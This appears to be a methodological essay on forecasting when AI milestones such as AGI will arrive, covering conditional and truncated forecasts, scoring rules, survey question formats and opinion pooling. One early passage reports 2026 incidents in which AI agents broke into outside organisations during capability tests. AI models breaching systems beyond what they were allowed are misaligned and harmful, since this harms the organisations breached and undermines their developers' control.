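|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| Slow | 50% | 20% | 10% |

If slowdowns were ruled out, the chance of arrival by 2030 would be 50%, the average of 90% on the fast path and 10% on the slow path. Futures in which no slowdown happens make up 60% of the total, and 40 of those 60 percentage points are on the slow path because fast progress often provokes a slowdown. The milestone arrives by 2030 in 22 of the 60 points, or 37%.

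The 60% and 50% are the same as in the earlier conversion, but the formula should use the 37% instead of the 50%. If the milestone has a 10% chance of arriving when there is a slowdown, the overall chance is 26%. Using the 50% gives 34%, which is too high. To convert a forecast that rules out slowdowns, a reader has to know how likely a slowdown is at each pace of progress, and a single q is not enough.

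The training pauses of 2026 show the mechanism on a small scale. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026), a post by OpenAI, adds that the company delayed its largest planned run of that kind of training until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It later reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

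OpenAI would not have had this reason to pause if the agents had been too weak to break into another company. A future without such pauses is therefore more likely to have weaker AI. It could also have more reckless companies, which might reach the milestone sooner, so the direction of the effect isn't certain. Pauses of a few weeks hardly change a date given to the nearest year, but a worse incident could lead governments to impose a pause that lasts for years.

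The AI Futures Project's phrase "conditional on" suggests that it selected only the futures without a slowdown. But its simulations contain no governments that could impose one, so their output is closer to a forecast with slowdowns ruled out. The August version also simulates the training of the leading company's model. The AI Futures Project says this will help it predict the effects of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI. Predicting those effects means imposing a slowdown and comparing the dates.

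A condition can also distort dates when progress and slowdowns are unrelated. Suppose the milestone has a constant yearly chance of arriving, with a median wait of ten years, and a slowdown that would stop all progress has the same constant yearly chance. The milestone comes first in half of all futures, with a median wait of five years. Late arrivals are scarce in those futures because a slowdown has had more time to come first. The condition "no slowdown before the milestone arrives" therefore acts like a cut-off whose date varies between futures. The median would remain ten years if slowdowns were ruled out entirely, or if the condition were "no slowdown before 2060".

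### Conditions that get lost

One objection to conditional forecasts is that readers forget the condition. The abstract of the AI Impacts survey begins its 2047 forecast with "If science continues undisrupted". The PYMNTS headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* leaves out the condition.

Specialists can also drop a forecast's qualifications when they report it. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its own report for this reason. Experts had predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The report had presented this as a 23% probability of the scenario, and the institute restored the original wording.

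Forecasters can reply that journalists misreport forecasts in other ways too, as when newspapers confused the AI Futures Project's modes with its medians, and that a condition is harder to lose when it is in the same sentence as the date than when it is in an appendix. Headlines are short, so this only partly answers the objection. Losing a condition does more harm when the condition is less likely to hold. In the 60% example, a reader who forgets the condition believes the probability is 50%, while the forecaster believes it is 34%. Forgetting a condition that is 98% likely to hold would make almost no difference. The case for publishing the unconditional figure beside the conditional one is therefore stronger when the condition is less likely.

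### Scoring a conditional forecast

Another objection is that nobody can score a conditional forecast if the condition fails. If governments halt AI training in 2027, no later event can show whether AC would have arrived in 2028. Forecasters can reduce this problem by also giving the probability of the condition. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, the two parts add up:

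log P(A and C) = log P(C) + log P(A | C)

Forecasters receive a score for the probability they gave the condition whether or not it holds, and a second score for the forecast that depends on it if it does.

Short-term predictions also help. The AI Futures Project compares AI progress with the pace in *AI 2027*, and in August 2026 it estimated that progress was 70% to 90% as fast. At 75% of that pace, AC would arrive in mid-2027. If a slowdown occurred in 2027, that date could no longer be checked, but the measurements made before the slowdown still could be.

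A vague condition is harder to deal with. If AC hasn't arrived by 2029, the forecasters could point to the pauses of 2026 and say that AI never progressed as fast as was technically feasible. They could prevent this by stating in advance what counts as a slowdown, such as a total of three months in which the leading company stops training its best models.

Scoring only the cases that meet a condition can also make an honest forecaster look wrong. In the example with two paths, someone who correctly says 50% for a world with slowdowns ruled out would see the milestone arrive in only 37% of the cases without a slowdown. Date conditions bias scores in favour of forecasters who predicted early dates. Nobody can tell whether a forecast "given AGI before 2100" applies until AGI arrives or the century ends, so until then only forecasts for milestones that came early have scores.

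### Zero probability after the cut-off

If a truncated forecast is scored as an ordinary one, it can receive a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no number of good forecasts elsewhere could offset. The truncated version of the invented forecast, for example, assigns zero probability to arrival after 2045. If the milestone arrives in 2046, the forecast's score is the logarithm of zero.

With natural logarithms, truncation at 2045 divides every earlier probability by 0.7, which improves the score by 0.36 if the milestone arrives in time. If the forecaster leaves 1% for later arrivals and "never" instead of zero, the improvement is 0.35, but the score is 3.4 worse than with the honest 30% if the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2045. The forecaster gives that a 30% chance, so the expected loss is 0.78. Leaving only 0.1% would nearly double it.

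Some scoring rules are less severe, such as the Brier score, which gives the truncated forecast a large but finite penalty if the milestone is late. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. With the four periods up to 2045 and a fifth category for everything else, a late milestone gives the truncated forecast a score of 1.27 and the full forecast 0.62.

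Switching scoring rules doesn't show whether the forecaster thought arrival after 2045 was impossible or only declined to forecast those years. If they thought it was impossible and it happens, they deserve a very bad score. If they only declined to forecast those years, the fair choice is to leave the conditional forecast unscored. Censoring the forecast, by recording 30% for "after 2045 or never", avoids this ambiguity. The forecast then gets a finite score under either rule, and the score can be calculated by the end of 2045.

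## How the question is asked

A survey can record late arrival dates and "never" only if its questions allow those answers. The four question formats in use differ in what they record about both.

### Four formats

A fixed-years question gives a list of years and asks how likely the milestone is to arrive by each one. A fixed-probabilities question gives a list of probabilities and asks for the year by which the milestone has each probability of arriving. A two-part question asks how likely the milestone is to arrive by a cut-off year and, assuming it does, when it will arrive. A gap question asks how long after one milestone another will arrive.

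The table gives honest answers to all four. The first three come from the forecaster with the original invented distribution, asked at the start of 2027, and the last comes from the two-milestone example with independent gaps.

| Format | Question | Answer | Late arrival | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed years | How likely within 10, 20 and 50 years? | 52%, 70.5%, 85.5% | Part of the remaining 14.5%, undated | Also part of the 14.5% |
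| Fixed probabilities | By when is the chance 10%, 50%, 90%? | End of 2028, 2035, 2085 | Dated as far as the 90% point | Somewhere in the last 10% |
| Two-part | How likely before 2100, and if so, when? | 90%, median autumn 2034 | Counts as "no" after the cut-off | Also counts as "no" |
| Gap | How long from A to B? | Median 5 years | Included, however late A is | Recorded only if the question allows it |

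A 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers used the first two formats to ask about human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which it defined as machines that do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives the fixed-years wording as "How likely is it that HLMI exists in 10 years? 20 years? 50 years?" and the fixed-probability wording as "How many years from now will HLMI exist with 10% probability?"

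The second wording assumes that HLMI will exist at some date. Someone who gives it a 20% chance of never existing cannot honestly name a 90% year. They can leave the answer blank, as two Samotsvety forecasters did, or write a very large number, which an analyst will read as a date.

Some surveys offer "never" as an answer. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes one in which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked fellows of AAAI, a scientific society for AI, when superintelligence would arrive. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never". Each fellow could choose only one answer, so the 25% is the share of fellows who chose "never", not the probability that any of them gave it. A fellow who thought "never" was 40% likely would probably have chosen a different answer.

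Some forecasting websites, such as Metaculus, ask people to draw a probability curve over a range of dates. If forecasters can put probability beyond the last date, the result is a censored forecast. If all the probability has to fit inside the range, they must either scale up the probabilities within it, which truncates the forecast, or put the excess at the end, which caps it. Two sites with different rules could therefore publish different medians for people with identical beliefs.

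### Seventeen years or thirty-four

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ* on methods. The 2023 survey is a good test of the first two formats because it assigned them at random. Its 2,778 respondents had all published in one of six leading AI venues the year before. Half got fixed years (usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead) and half got fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and each person kept the same format throughout.

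Grace and colleagues received 1,714 answers to their main question, about machines that can do every task. The 50% date was 34 years away for people asked to give probabilities for fixed years and 17 years away for people asked to give years for fixed probabilities. The published median of 2047, 24 years away, gives the two formats equal weight.

Answers in the two formats differ by more than the 13 years that the combined median moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That movement was still real, since even the later of the two 2023 answers was sooner than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. Asking about fixed years had also produced later dates in earlier rounds. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate.

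The treatment of "never" may explain part of the difference. Suppose people who get fixed probabilities silently assume that the milestone will arrive, people who get fixed years don't, and the milestone has a constant yearly chance of arriving if it ever does. The same beliefs would then produce both 17 and 34 years if the probability of "never" were one third. LEAP's median expert gave only 20% to AGI after 2100 and "never" together, and even a 20% probability of "never" would stretch 17 years only to 24, less than half of the way to 34. Something else must explain the rest, such as a possible reluctance to write down high probabilities, or the mention of 50 years, which people may take as a hint that such dates are reasonable.

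Whichever format people get, AI Impacts analyses their answers as if the milestone will eventually arrive. It turns each person's three answers into a full distribution by fitting a gamma curve, a flexible shape that always reaches 100% in the end. Suppose someone gives 10% within 10 years, 19% within 20 and 41% within 50. These answers fit a constant yearly chance, which is one kind of gamma curve, with a median of about 66 years. But someone who thinks there is a 55% chance that the milestone never arrives, and who therefore has no median, could give the same three answers. The survey can't distinguish these two people, so the analysis gives both a median of 66 years.

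### Every task or every occupation

The 2023 survey also asked 774 people when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. In all four surveys, the date for every occupation was at least half a century later than the date for every task. It should be no later, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

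| Survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Ratio of the two waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 4.1 |

The 2016 row comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which had 352 respondents. The 2024 row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the newest survey. Both dates have moved closer to the present since 2016, and the gap between them has shrunk from 77 to 56 years, but the time until the occupations date has grown as a multiple of the time until the tasks date.

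Only the tasks question includes the assumption about disruption to science, but the two questions also differ in other ways. Before the occupations question, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. They most often suggested computing and mathematical jobs. People who have just thought of a very hard case may well give a later date for all jobs together. Grace and colleagues add that people may picture physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may give the date when they expect employers to adopt the machines, despite being told to consider only feasibility.

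The late date also depends on the fitted curves. In the fixed-years format, respondents usually gave no probabilities for dates after 2073, so a median of 2116 is more than forty years past the last year they considered. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* puts the 80% date for occupations at 2843 in its version of the standard analysis. That date results from very large numbers in the fixed-probabilities answers, extrapolation of the fixed-years answers, or both, and gives almost no information about the 29th century. The paper also combines the tasks and occupations answers, with some other changes of method, and gets a median of 2073. It finds that people quote the tasks result far more often than the occupations result.

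All of these figures are dated, even the newest. AI Impacts collected the answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so the 2042 forecast predates two years of rapid progress. It invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less in the venues where AI Impacts finds its names.

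Forecasts also depend on who answers, though in 2023 they depended more on the wording. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. The question format shifted the forecast by 17 years, and the choice between asking about tasks and asking about occupations shifted it by 69. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

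### A fixed-years example from 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) over four months in 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts until the end of October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One question was whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the superforecasters' median probabilities as 1.0% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100.

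Those answers don't include a median date. Linear interpolation between the last two puts the median at about 2077. If arrival by 2100 is assumed, the median is the year when the cumulative probability is half of the 74.8% for 2100, or 37.4%, which is about 2066. The 2047 date that superforecasters gave LEAP in 2026 also assumes arrival before 2100, so it is comparable to the 2066 figure.

The median dates depend a good deal on the assumption of a straight line between the answers for 2050 and 2100. The answers alone show only that the unconditional and conditional medians both fall between those years. Assuming a constant yearly chance instead of constant density puts them at 2070 and 2060, respectively. The choice of curve therefore moves the medians by five to seven years, and the condition moves them by ten or eleven. A question about 2075 would have removed most of the uncertainty about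 the curve.

The sample is also small. Between 27 and 32 superforecasters answered, depending on the year. Only five AI specialists did, so each of their medians (9%, 46% and 87%) is a single person's answer.

The tournament also included a fixed-probabilities question about "advanced AI". To qualify, a system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a classic Atari game within 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 5% chance by 2035 and a 95% chance by 2120. Hadshar infers that they saw this milestone as easier than Bostrom's AGI. That may be right, but the difference in question format could also produce this pattern. The wait to 2077 is about one and a half times the wait to 2060, and in the AI Impacts survey, changing the format alone doubled the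 wait for a single milestone.

Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the answer format. In an institute survey published in 2023, people who answered in percentages gave a median chance of human extinction by 2100 of 5%. When the question asked for odds of one in some number and included examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The superforecasters' 1.0% for 2030 could be similarly sensitive to format, although they have far more practice with percentages than most people.

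### Forecasting what people will think

Forecasters answering the Bostrom question predict one man's opinion, while those answering LEAP's AGI question predict when most panellists will agree that AGI exists.

The Forecasting Research Institute has good reason to settle its AGI question by a vote. Its definition of AGI covers at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Nobody is likely to run that test in full, so someone has to judge whether AI meets the definition.

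The date of a vote can differ from the date AGI arrives. If most panellists took two years to recognise AGI, every forecast date would be two years late, and an arrival in 2099 would count as "no". The panel could also agree too early, or never agree about a system that met the definition. The missing 20% therefore also covers AGI that most panellists dispute. The institute plans to run LEAP only through 2028, so panellists who forecast a vote in 2050 have to imagine who would vote.

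The question at least asks for the probability of a definite event. The 2025 question instead described slow, moderate and rapid progress to 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match at the end of that year. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute misreported as a probability.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected in November 2025 that a share of votes isn't a probability. A panellist who is 51% sure that the slow scenario will get 30% of the votes would give the same answer, 30%, as one who is 99% sure. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

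The expected share of votes is an average over possible futures:

expected share = sum of (probability of each future × share of votes in that future)

If the panel would be unanimous in every future, the expected share for the rapid scenario equals the probability of rapid progress, so both are 23%. But a panellist who is certain that opinion will split, with 23% choosing "rapid" and the rest choosing something slower, would also answer 23% while giving the rapid scenario no chance of winning the vote. Real beliefs lie somewhere between these cases, and the answers don't show where.

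The critic posed a harder case, in which someone thinks there is a 51% chance of an unmistakable technological explosion by 2030 and a 49% chance of no progress at all. The expected share for "rapid" is then 51%, but the most likely share and the median share are both 100%, and the question didn't make clear which of these to give. A member of the institute's staff first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, partly because the institute can reward accuracy on questions that a later vote can settle. The institute had corrected the report by early December.

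The scenarios also capped the answers. Even the slow one has AI doing about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and the critic complained that people who expected less had no option to choose. Staff replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario and anything faster than the rapid one. That is a fair reading of the question, but it puts both quite fast progress and no progress in the slow category, just as a capped forecast groups 2046 with "never".

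The AGI question of 2026 avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities by setting a threshold, but small differences in the panel can then change the forecast a lot. A forecaster who is sure that 45% of the panel will agree by 2050 should give that year a probability of zero, and one who is sure of 55% should give it 100%.

### Asking for the gap directly

Asking directly about the gap between two milestones avoids having to pair up dates from separate answers. The question can use either the fixed-years or the fixed-probabilities format. Lifland's 60% chance of less than three years from AC to ASI is a fixed-years answer, and Alexander's quartiles are fixed-probabilities answers. If the format affects answers about gaps as it affects answers about dates, one person could give a much longer gap in the fixed-years format than in the fixed-probabilities format.

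The question should also specify which futures it covers. In the earlier example where the gap is short when A arrives early, the median gap is 5 years across all futures but only 1 year if A arrives in 2028, the most likely date. Someone who answers by picturing the most likely scenario will say 1 year. In the example where the gap is long when A arrives early, they will say 20 years.

A question about the gap between milestones A and B needs a rule for when either fails to arrive. If A never arrives, the fair course is to cancel the question. If A arrives but B doesn't, cancelling would be a mistake because it would drop the longest gaps. If a question closes in 2050 and every unfinished case is cancelled, forecasters are estimating the median gap given that B arrives by 2050. In the example with independent gaps, that median was 1 year, while the true median was 5. Forecasters who understood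 the rule would be right to answer 1 year. The organiser could instead record an unfinished gap as "longer than the time since A" and allow "never" as an answer, which keeps those cases in the data as censored observations.

### Checking one answer against another

Asking about the same belief twice shows whether people's answers are consistent. In a follow-up survey the institute sent to participants after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median chance of 3.8% that AI would be "transformative" by 2070, which the survey defined as world output growing more than 15% in a year. When asked about growth of that size by 2100, without the label, they gave 3%. The second figure should have been at least as high as the first, because any growth by 2070 also counts as growth by 2100. The 58 experts' medians dropped further, from 16% by 2070 to 10% by 2100. If the same people answered both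 questions, at least some of them contradicted themselves, because consistent individual answers would have produced consistent medians.

The survey's AGI answers look odd too. Superforecasters gave a median of 13% for AGI by 2070, although the smaller group who had also answered the Bostrom question in the tournament had given 21% by 2050. The definitions differ, so these answers don't strictly contradict each other. But Hadshar also found that about 26% of superforecasters put AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, while about 38% agreed that AGI will arise within the next 50 years, even though the two deadlines are only about two years apart.

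A large survey on AI and the US economy checked whether people's conditional forecasts were consistent with their unconditional ones. Economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public forecast growth and other outcomes overall, and also under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Because the three scenarios were meant to cover every possibility, a person's overall median has to lie between their lowest and highest scenario medians. The researchers invited the specialists and superforecasters to reconsider answers that failed this or other tests, then removed the answers that still failed. For growth, this removed 13 of 159 economists, AI specialists and superforecasters, and 140 of 401 members of the public, who had no chance to revise. The group medians hardly changed.

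The test is lenient, since someone who thinks rapid progress is only 10% likely can give an overall forecast close to their forecast for rapid progress and still pass. Even so, about a third of the public failed it, which is a reason for caution about surveys that ask untrained people for conditional forecasts.

Panellists could make a similar mistake with LEAP's AGI question. A panellist might give an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and then forget the condition when naming the year. Their 2050 would then already be an unconditional median, and converting it to 2057 or 2058 would be wrong. The published quartiles allow a rough check. If they were unconditional, the probability of AGI would rise from 50% to 75% between 2050 and 2065, or 1.7 points a year, and then by only 5 points over the next 35 years, or 0.14 points a year. If they were conditional, the pace would fall from 1.33 points a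 year to 0.57. The smaller fall seems more natural, so most panellists probably remembered the condition, although someone who expects AGI by about 2065 or not at all would give answers with the steeper fall. To check, the institute could ask a random half of the panel directly for the chance of AGI by 2050 and compare their answers with the chance implied by the other half's two answers.

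## Combining forecasts that are cut off or conditional

Most published timelines combine forecasts from several people or models. This requires choosing a formula and, if the result is conditional, deciding whether to apply the condition before or after combining. Each choice can move the median by years, even when the individual forecasts stay the same.

### Five methods, two forecasters

Ana is certain that a milestone will arrive by the end of 2100, and her median is the end of 2035. Ben gives it a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2100 and a 60% chance of never arriving. His median, given arrival by 2100, is the end of 2060. Both forecasts start in 2027 and spread the probability of arrival evenly up to the stated median, then evenly from there to the end of 2100.

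| | Ana | Ben | Ben, given arrival by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2035 | 50% | 8% | 20% |
| 2036–2060 | 45% | 12% | 30% |
| 2061–2100 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Never | 0% | 60% | |
| Median | end of 2035 | none | end of 2060 |

A linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities for each date:

F(t) = w₁ × F₁(t) + w₂ × F₂(t)

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. With equal weights, the pool gives 29% by the end of 2035, 57.5% by 2060 and 70% by 2100, so its median is in mid-2054.

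A logarithmic pool multiplies the densities, with the weights as powers, and rescales the result to sum to 100%:

f(t) = c × f₁(t)^w₁ × f₂(t)^w₂

With equal weights, this is the square root of the product. Ana and Ben use the same periods, so we can use the period totals: √(50 × 8) = 20, √(45 × 12) = 23.2, √(5 × 20) = 10, and √(0 × 60) = 0 for "never". Rescaling gives 37.6%, 43.6%, 18.8% and 0%, with a median in early 2043.

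Quantile averaging takes the mean of the dates that forecasters give for the same probability. Ana's forecast reaches 20% in the summer of 2030 and Ben's at the end of 2060, so the combined 20% date is in the autumn of 2045. There is no combined 50% date because Ben's forecast never reaches 50%.

The geometric mean of odds converts each cumulative probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), raises each forecaster's odds to the power of their weight, and multiplies the results. By the end of 2035, Ana's odds are 1 and Ben's are 0.087, so the combined odds are 0.295, a probability of 23%. With two equally weighted forecasters, the combined probability reaches 50% when their individual probabilities add up to 100%. The linear pool also reaches 50% then, so both methods put the median in mid-2054.

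The remaining option is the median across forecasters, which is the middle answer. With only two forecasters there is no middle answer, so the usual convention is to use the midpoint of their answers. This is the same as the linear pool if the answers are probabilities, and the same as quantile averaging if they are dates.

| Method | Median, all cases | Combine, then condition on arrival by 2100 | Condition, then combine |
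|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | mid-2054 | spring 2041 | end of 2045 |
| Logarithmic pool | early 2043 | early 2043 | early 2043 |
| Quantile averaging | none | autumn 2045 | mid-2048 |
| Geometric mean of odds | mid-2054 | mid-2054 | end of 2045 |

With an odd number of forecasters, taking the median over probabilities gives the same result as taking it over dates. AI Impacts noticed this in its survey analysis and believed it was probably a theorem, but had not found a proof. The proof is short. If more than half of the forecasters give a probability of at least p by date t, then the median date for p is no later than t, and the median probability at t is at least p. With an even number, the two medians can differ because each is the midpoint of the two middle values, as the example of Ana and Ben shows.

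### Condition first or combine first

The linear pool gives 2041 or 2045 depending on the order. To see why, write each forecaster's cumulative probability as Fᵢ(t) = Fᵢ(T) × Gᵢ(t), where T is the cut-off and Gᵢ is the forecast given arrival by T. Conditioning the pool on arrival by T then gives

F(t) / F(T) = (w₁F₁(T) × G₁(t) + w₂F₂(T) × G₂(t)) / (w₁F₁(T) + w₂F₂(T))

Averaging the forecasts first and then conditioning on arrival by T gives an average of the conditional forecasts, with each person's weight proportional to their original weight wᵢ times their probability of arrival by T, Fᵢ(T). Ana gave arrival by 2100 a probability of 100% and Ben gave it 40%, so if they start with equal weights, she ends up with 100/140 of the weight, or 71%, and he has 29%. Conditioning each forecast first and then averaging gives them 50% each. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) credits the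 general form of this result to Howard Raiffa's work in 1968.

The difference between the two answers at any date t is

covariance of Fᵢ(T) and Gᵢ(t) / average of Fᵢ(T)

with both calculated using the original weights. If the people who are more confident of arrival also expect it sooner, the covariance is positive and combining first gives the earlier date. If everyone gives arrival by T the same probability, the order doesn't matter. An older theorem by Albert Madansky, which Elkin and Pettigrew also present, covers the case of two people. The order is irrelevant only if they agree about the condition, agree about the conditional forecast, or one of them has all the weight.

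Elkin and Pettigrew use the example of a horse race to defend the change of weights. Daniel and Fang are equally expert, but Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar very likely won yesterday, and Fang thinks that very unlikely. They then read that Sugar won. Daniel's track record is now better, so his forecast for today's race should count for more.

The same reasoning applies when an AI milestone fails to arrive. If it has not arrived by the end of 2035, Ana had put half of her probability on dates that have now passed, and Ben only 8% of his. Conditioning the linear pool on this gives Ana 35% of the weight and Ben 65%, and puts the chance of "never" at 42%. Updating each forecast separately and averaging with equal weights would give 33%. The 42% figure makes more sense, because Ben's forecast has done better.

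However, nobody has learned that AGI will arrive before 2100. Whether a hypothetical arrival should reduce Ben's weight depends on why he doubts AGI will arrive by then. If he thinks AI research is much harder than Ana does, an arrival this century would be evidence against his whole view, including his dates. If he expects AI to progress quickly but thinks a nuclear war will probably end the research, an arrival would show only that war hadn't stopped the research. His dates would be as credible as before, so equal weights would be better.

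Someone who takes the second view can average the probabilities of arrival and the conditional forecasts separately, then multiply the two averages. For Ana and Ben, this gives a 70% chance of arrival by 2100, the same as the linear pool, but moves the unconditional median from mid-2054 to the spring of 2060. The median is later because averaging separately ignores the link between Ana's confidence and her early dates.

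### Why the logarithmic pool ignores the order

Conditioning on arrival by T means multiplying each density by a function L(t), which is 1 up to T and 0 afterwards, and rescaling. If everyone does this before combining, the logarithmic pool is proportional to

(f₁L)^w₁ × (f₂L)^w₂ = f₁^w₁ × f₂^w₂ × L^(w₁ + w₂) = f₁^w₁ × f₂^w₂ × L

The weights add up to 1, so L appears once, as it does if the conditioning comes last. The rescaling only changes the constant. Dietrich and List (2014) give this proof in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* for any evidence that everyone receives, and treat conditioning on an event as a limiting case. They call the property external Bayesianity, a term they trace to Madansky.

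*A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) showed that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only formula with this property. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) described all the formulas that have it. Dietrich and List mention one wider family, in which the weights may depend on the forecasts in a restricted way.

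Dietrich and List value the property because, without it, someone who controls when information comes out can influence the group's answer. A survey team that uses a linear pool could similarly choose to publish either 2041 or 2045 as Ana and Ben's group median given arrival by 2100.

When forecasters disagree about when a milestone will arrive, the logarithmic pool can lower the combined probability that it arrives at all. Suppose two people both give a milestone a 50% chance of ever arriving. One puts 40% on the first half of the century and 10% on the second, and the other puts 10% on the first half and 40% on the second. The geometric means for the first half, the second half and never are 20%, 20% and 50%, which rescale to 22%, 22% and 56%. The pool therefore gives a 44% chance of arrival, although both people said 50%.

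Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate the same effect with weather. Two forecasters both give a 50% chance of no rain but disagree about whether any rain would be light or heavy. Geometric pooling over "no rain", "light rain" and "heavy rain" gives a 52% chance of no rain, while pooling over just "rain" and "no rain" gives 50%. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, a post about this inconsistency, argues that it comes from merging outcomes rather than from geometric pooling, since Bayesian updating is not well defined for the merged outcomes either.

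The effect also explains why the geometric mean of odds behaves differently from the logarithmic pool. The geometric mean merges all dates up to t into "arrived" and all the rest into "not arrived" before combining, so the proof above doesn't cover it. For Ana and Ben, conditioning first gives the end of 2045 and conditioning last gives mid-2054. The order moves the date in the opposite direction from the linear pool because Ana's certainty raises the combined probability of arrival by 2100 to 100%, so conditioning last removes nothing.

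Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling when everyone has the same information but interprets it differently. When people have separate private evidence, they recommend multiplying the probabilities without taking a root. If several experts each reach 90% from independent evidence, the combined probability should then be above 90%. For Ana and Ben, multiplying the densities with no prior preference among dates puts the median at the end of 2033, earlier than Ana's median. This result would be hard to justify if both forecasters mostly read the same public papers and benchmark results.

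### "Never", zeros and mixed cut-offs

Averaging forecasts by quantile gives "never" the highest probability that anyone in the group gave it. Ana rules out "never" and Ben gives it a 60% chance, so averaging their dates also gives 60%. One person who thinks a milestone will probably never arrive can therefore leave the combined forecast without a median date, however many other people take part.

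Very large answers distort a mean nearly as much as "never" does. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median answer for a 50% chance of machines doing every occupation was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years. If half of the 774 people who answered the occupations question were asked for a number of years, one answer of 300 million years would be enough to produce that mean. AI Impacts rejected averaging years for this reason.

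A median across forecasters can handle such answers. If Cara, whose median is 2050, joins Ana and Ben, the group's median is 2050 whether Ben answers 2101, 300 million years or "never". The group has no median date only if more than half of its members have none. But the group's median doesn't show how sceptical Ben is.

A logarithmic pool gives zero probability to any outcome that one of the forecasts gives zero. Dietrich and List restrict the method to forecasts that give every outcome some probability, since otherwise every outcome could end up with zero. Because Ana gives "never" 0%, the pooled probability is also 0%, even though Ben gives it 60%. If she moved 1% of her probability to "never", the pool would give it 13%, and the unconditional median would move from early 2043 to spring 2047. The median given arrival by 2100 would stay in early 2043.

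A truncated forecast has zeros at every date after its cut-off. Putting one into a logarithmic pool as if it were complete removes all probability after the cut-off from the pooled forecast, even if its weight is only 1%, because zero to any positive power is zero.

AI Impacts couldn't use the geometric mean of odds on its survey because, in nearly every year, many respondents' fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and many people had typed in 0% or 100% themselves. A single such value forces the combined probability to 0% or 100%. AI Impacts tried moving extreme values inward before combining them. The result looked like an ordinary average of probabilities when the limits were about 10% and 90%, but AI Impacts considered those limits far too severe because the survey itself asks people for the dates by which they put the probability at 10% and 90%.

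Truncated forecasts distort a linear pool less dramatically, so the mistake is easier to miss. If Ben publishes only his forecast given arrival by 2100, and someone averages it with Ana's as though it were complete, the median is the end of 2045. With his full forecast it is mid-2054. For each truncated forecast, the error in the pooled probability at date t is

wᵢ × Fᵢ(t) × (1 / Fᵢ(T) − 1)

which is never negative, so the error always pulls the result earlier. It is largest for the forecasters who were least confident of arrival.

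An analyst can correct for this by asking each forecaster for Fᵢ(T) and multiplying the truncated forecast by it. If Ben's figure is unknown, the pooled median could be anywhere from the end of 2045, if he is certain of arrival by 2100, to the end of 2100, if he thinks arrival by then is impossible. When forecasts have different cut-offs, an analyst can condition them all on arrival by the earliest cut-off before combining them, since a forecast truncated at 2100 can be truncated again at 2050 but one truncated at 2050 can't be extended.

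### The curves behind the AI Impacts dates

The AI Impacts surveys' published dates come from linear pools. For each milestone, the analysts average the probabilities from all respondents' gamma curves and take the year in which the average reaches 50%.

A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass through two of a person's three answers but usually not all three. AI Impacts found that the worst fits matched two answers and missed the third. In one case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve was at 99.98%. This happened because the fitting rule minimised squared differences between probabilities, which counts a change from 94% to 99% the same as one from 50% to 55%. A logarithmic rule avoided the worst cases, and more flexible curves matched all three answers, but neither change moved the averaged curve much.

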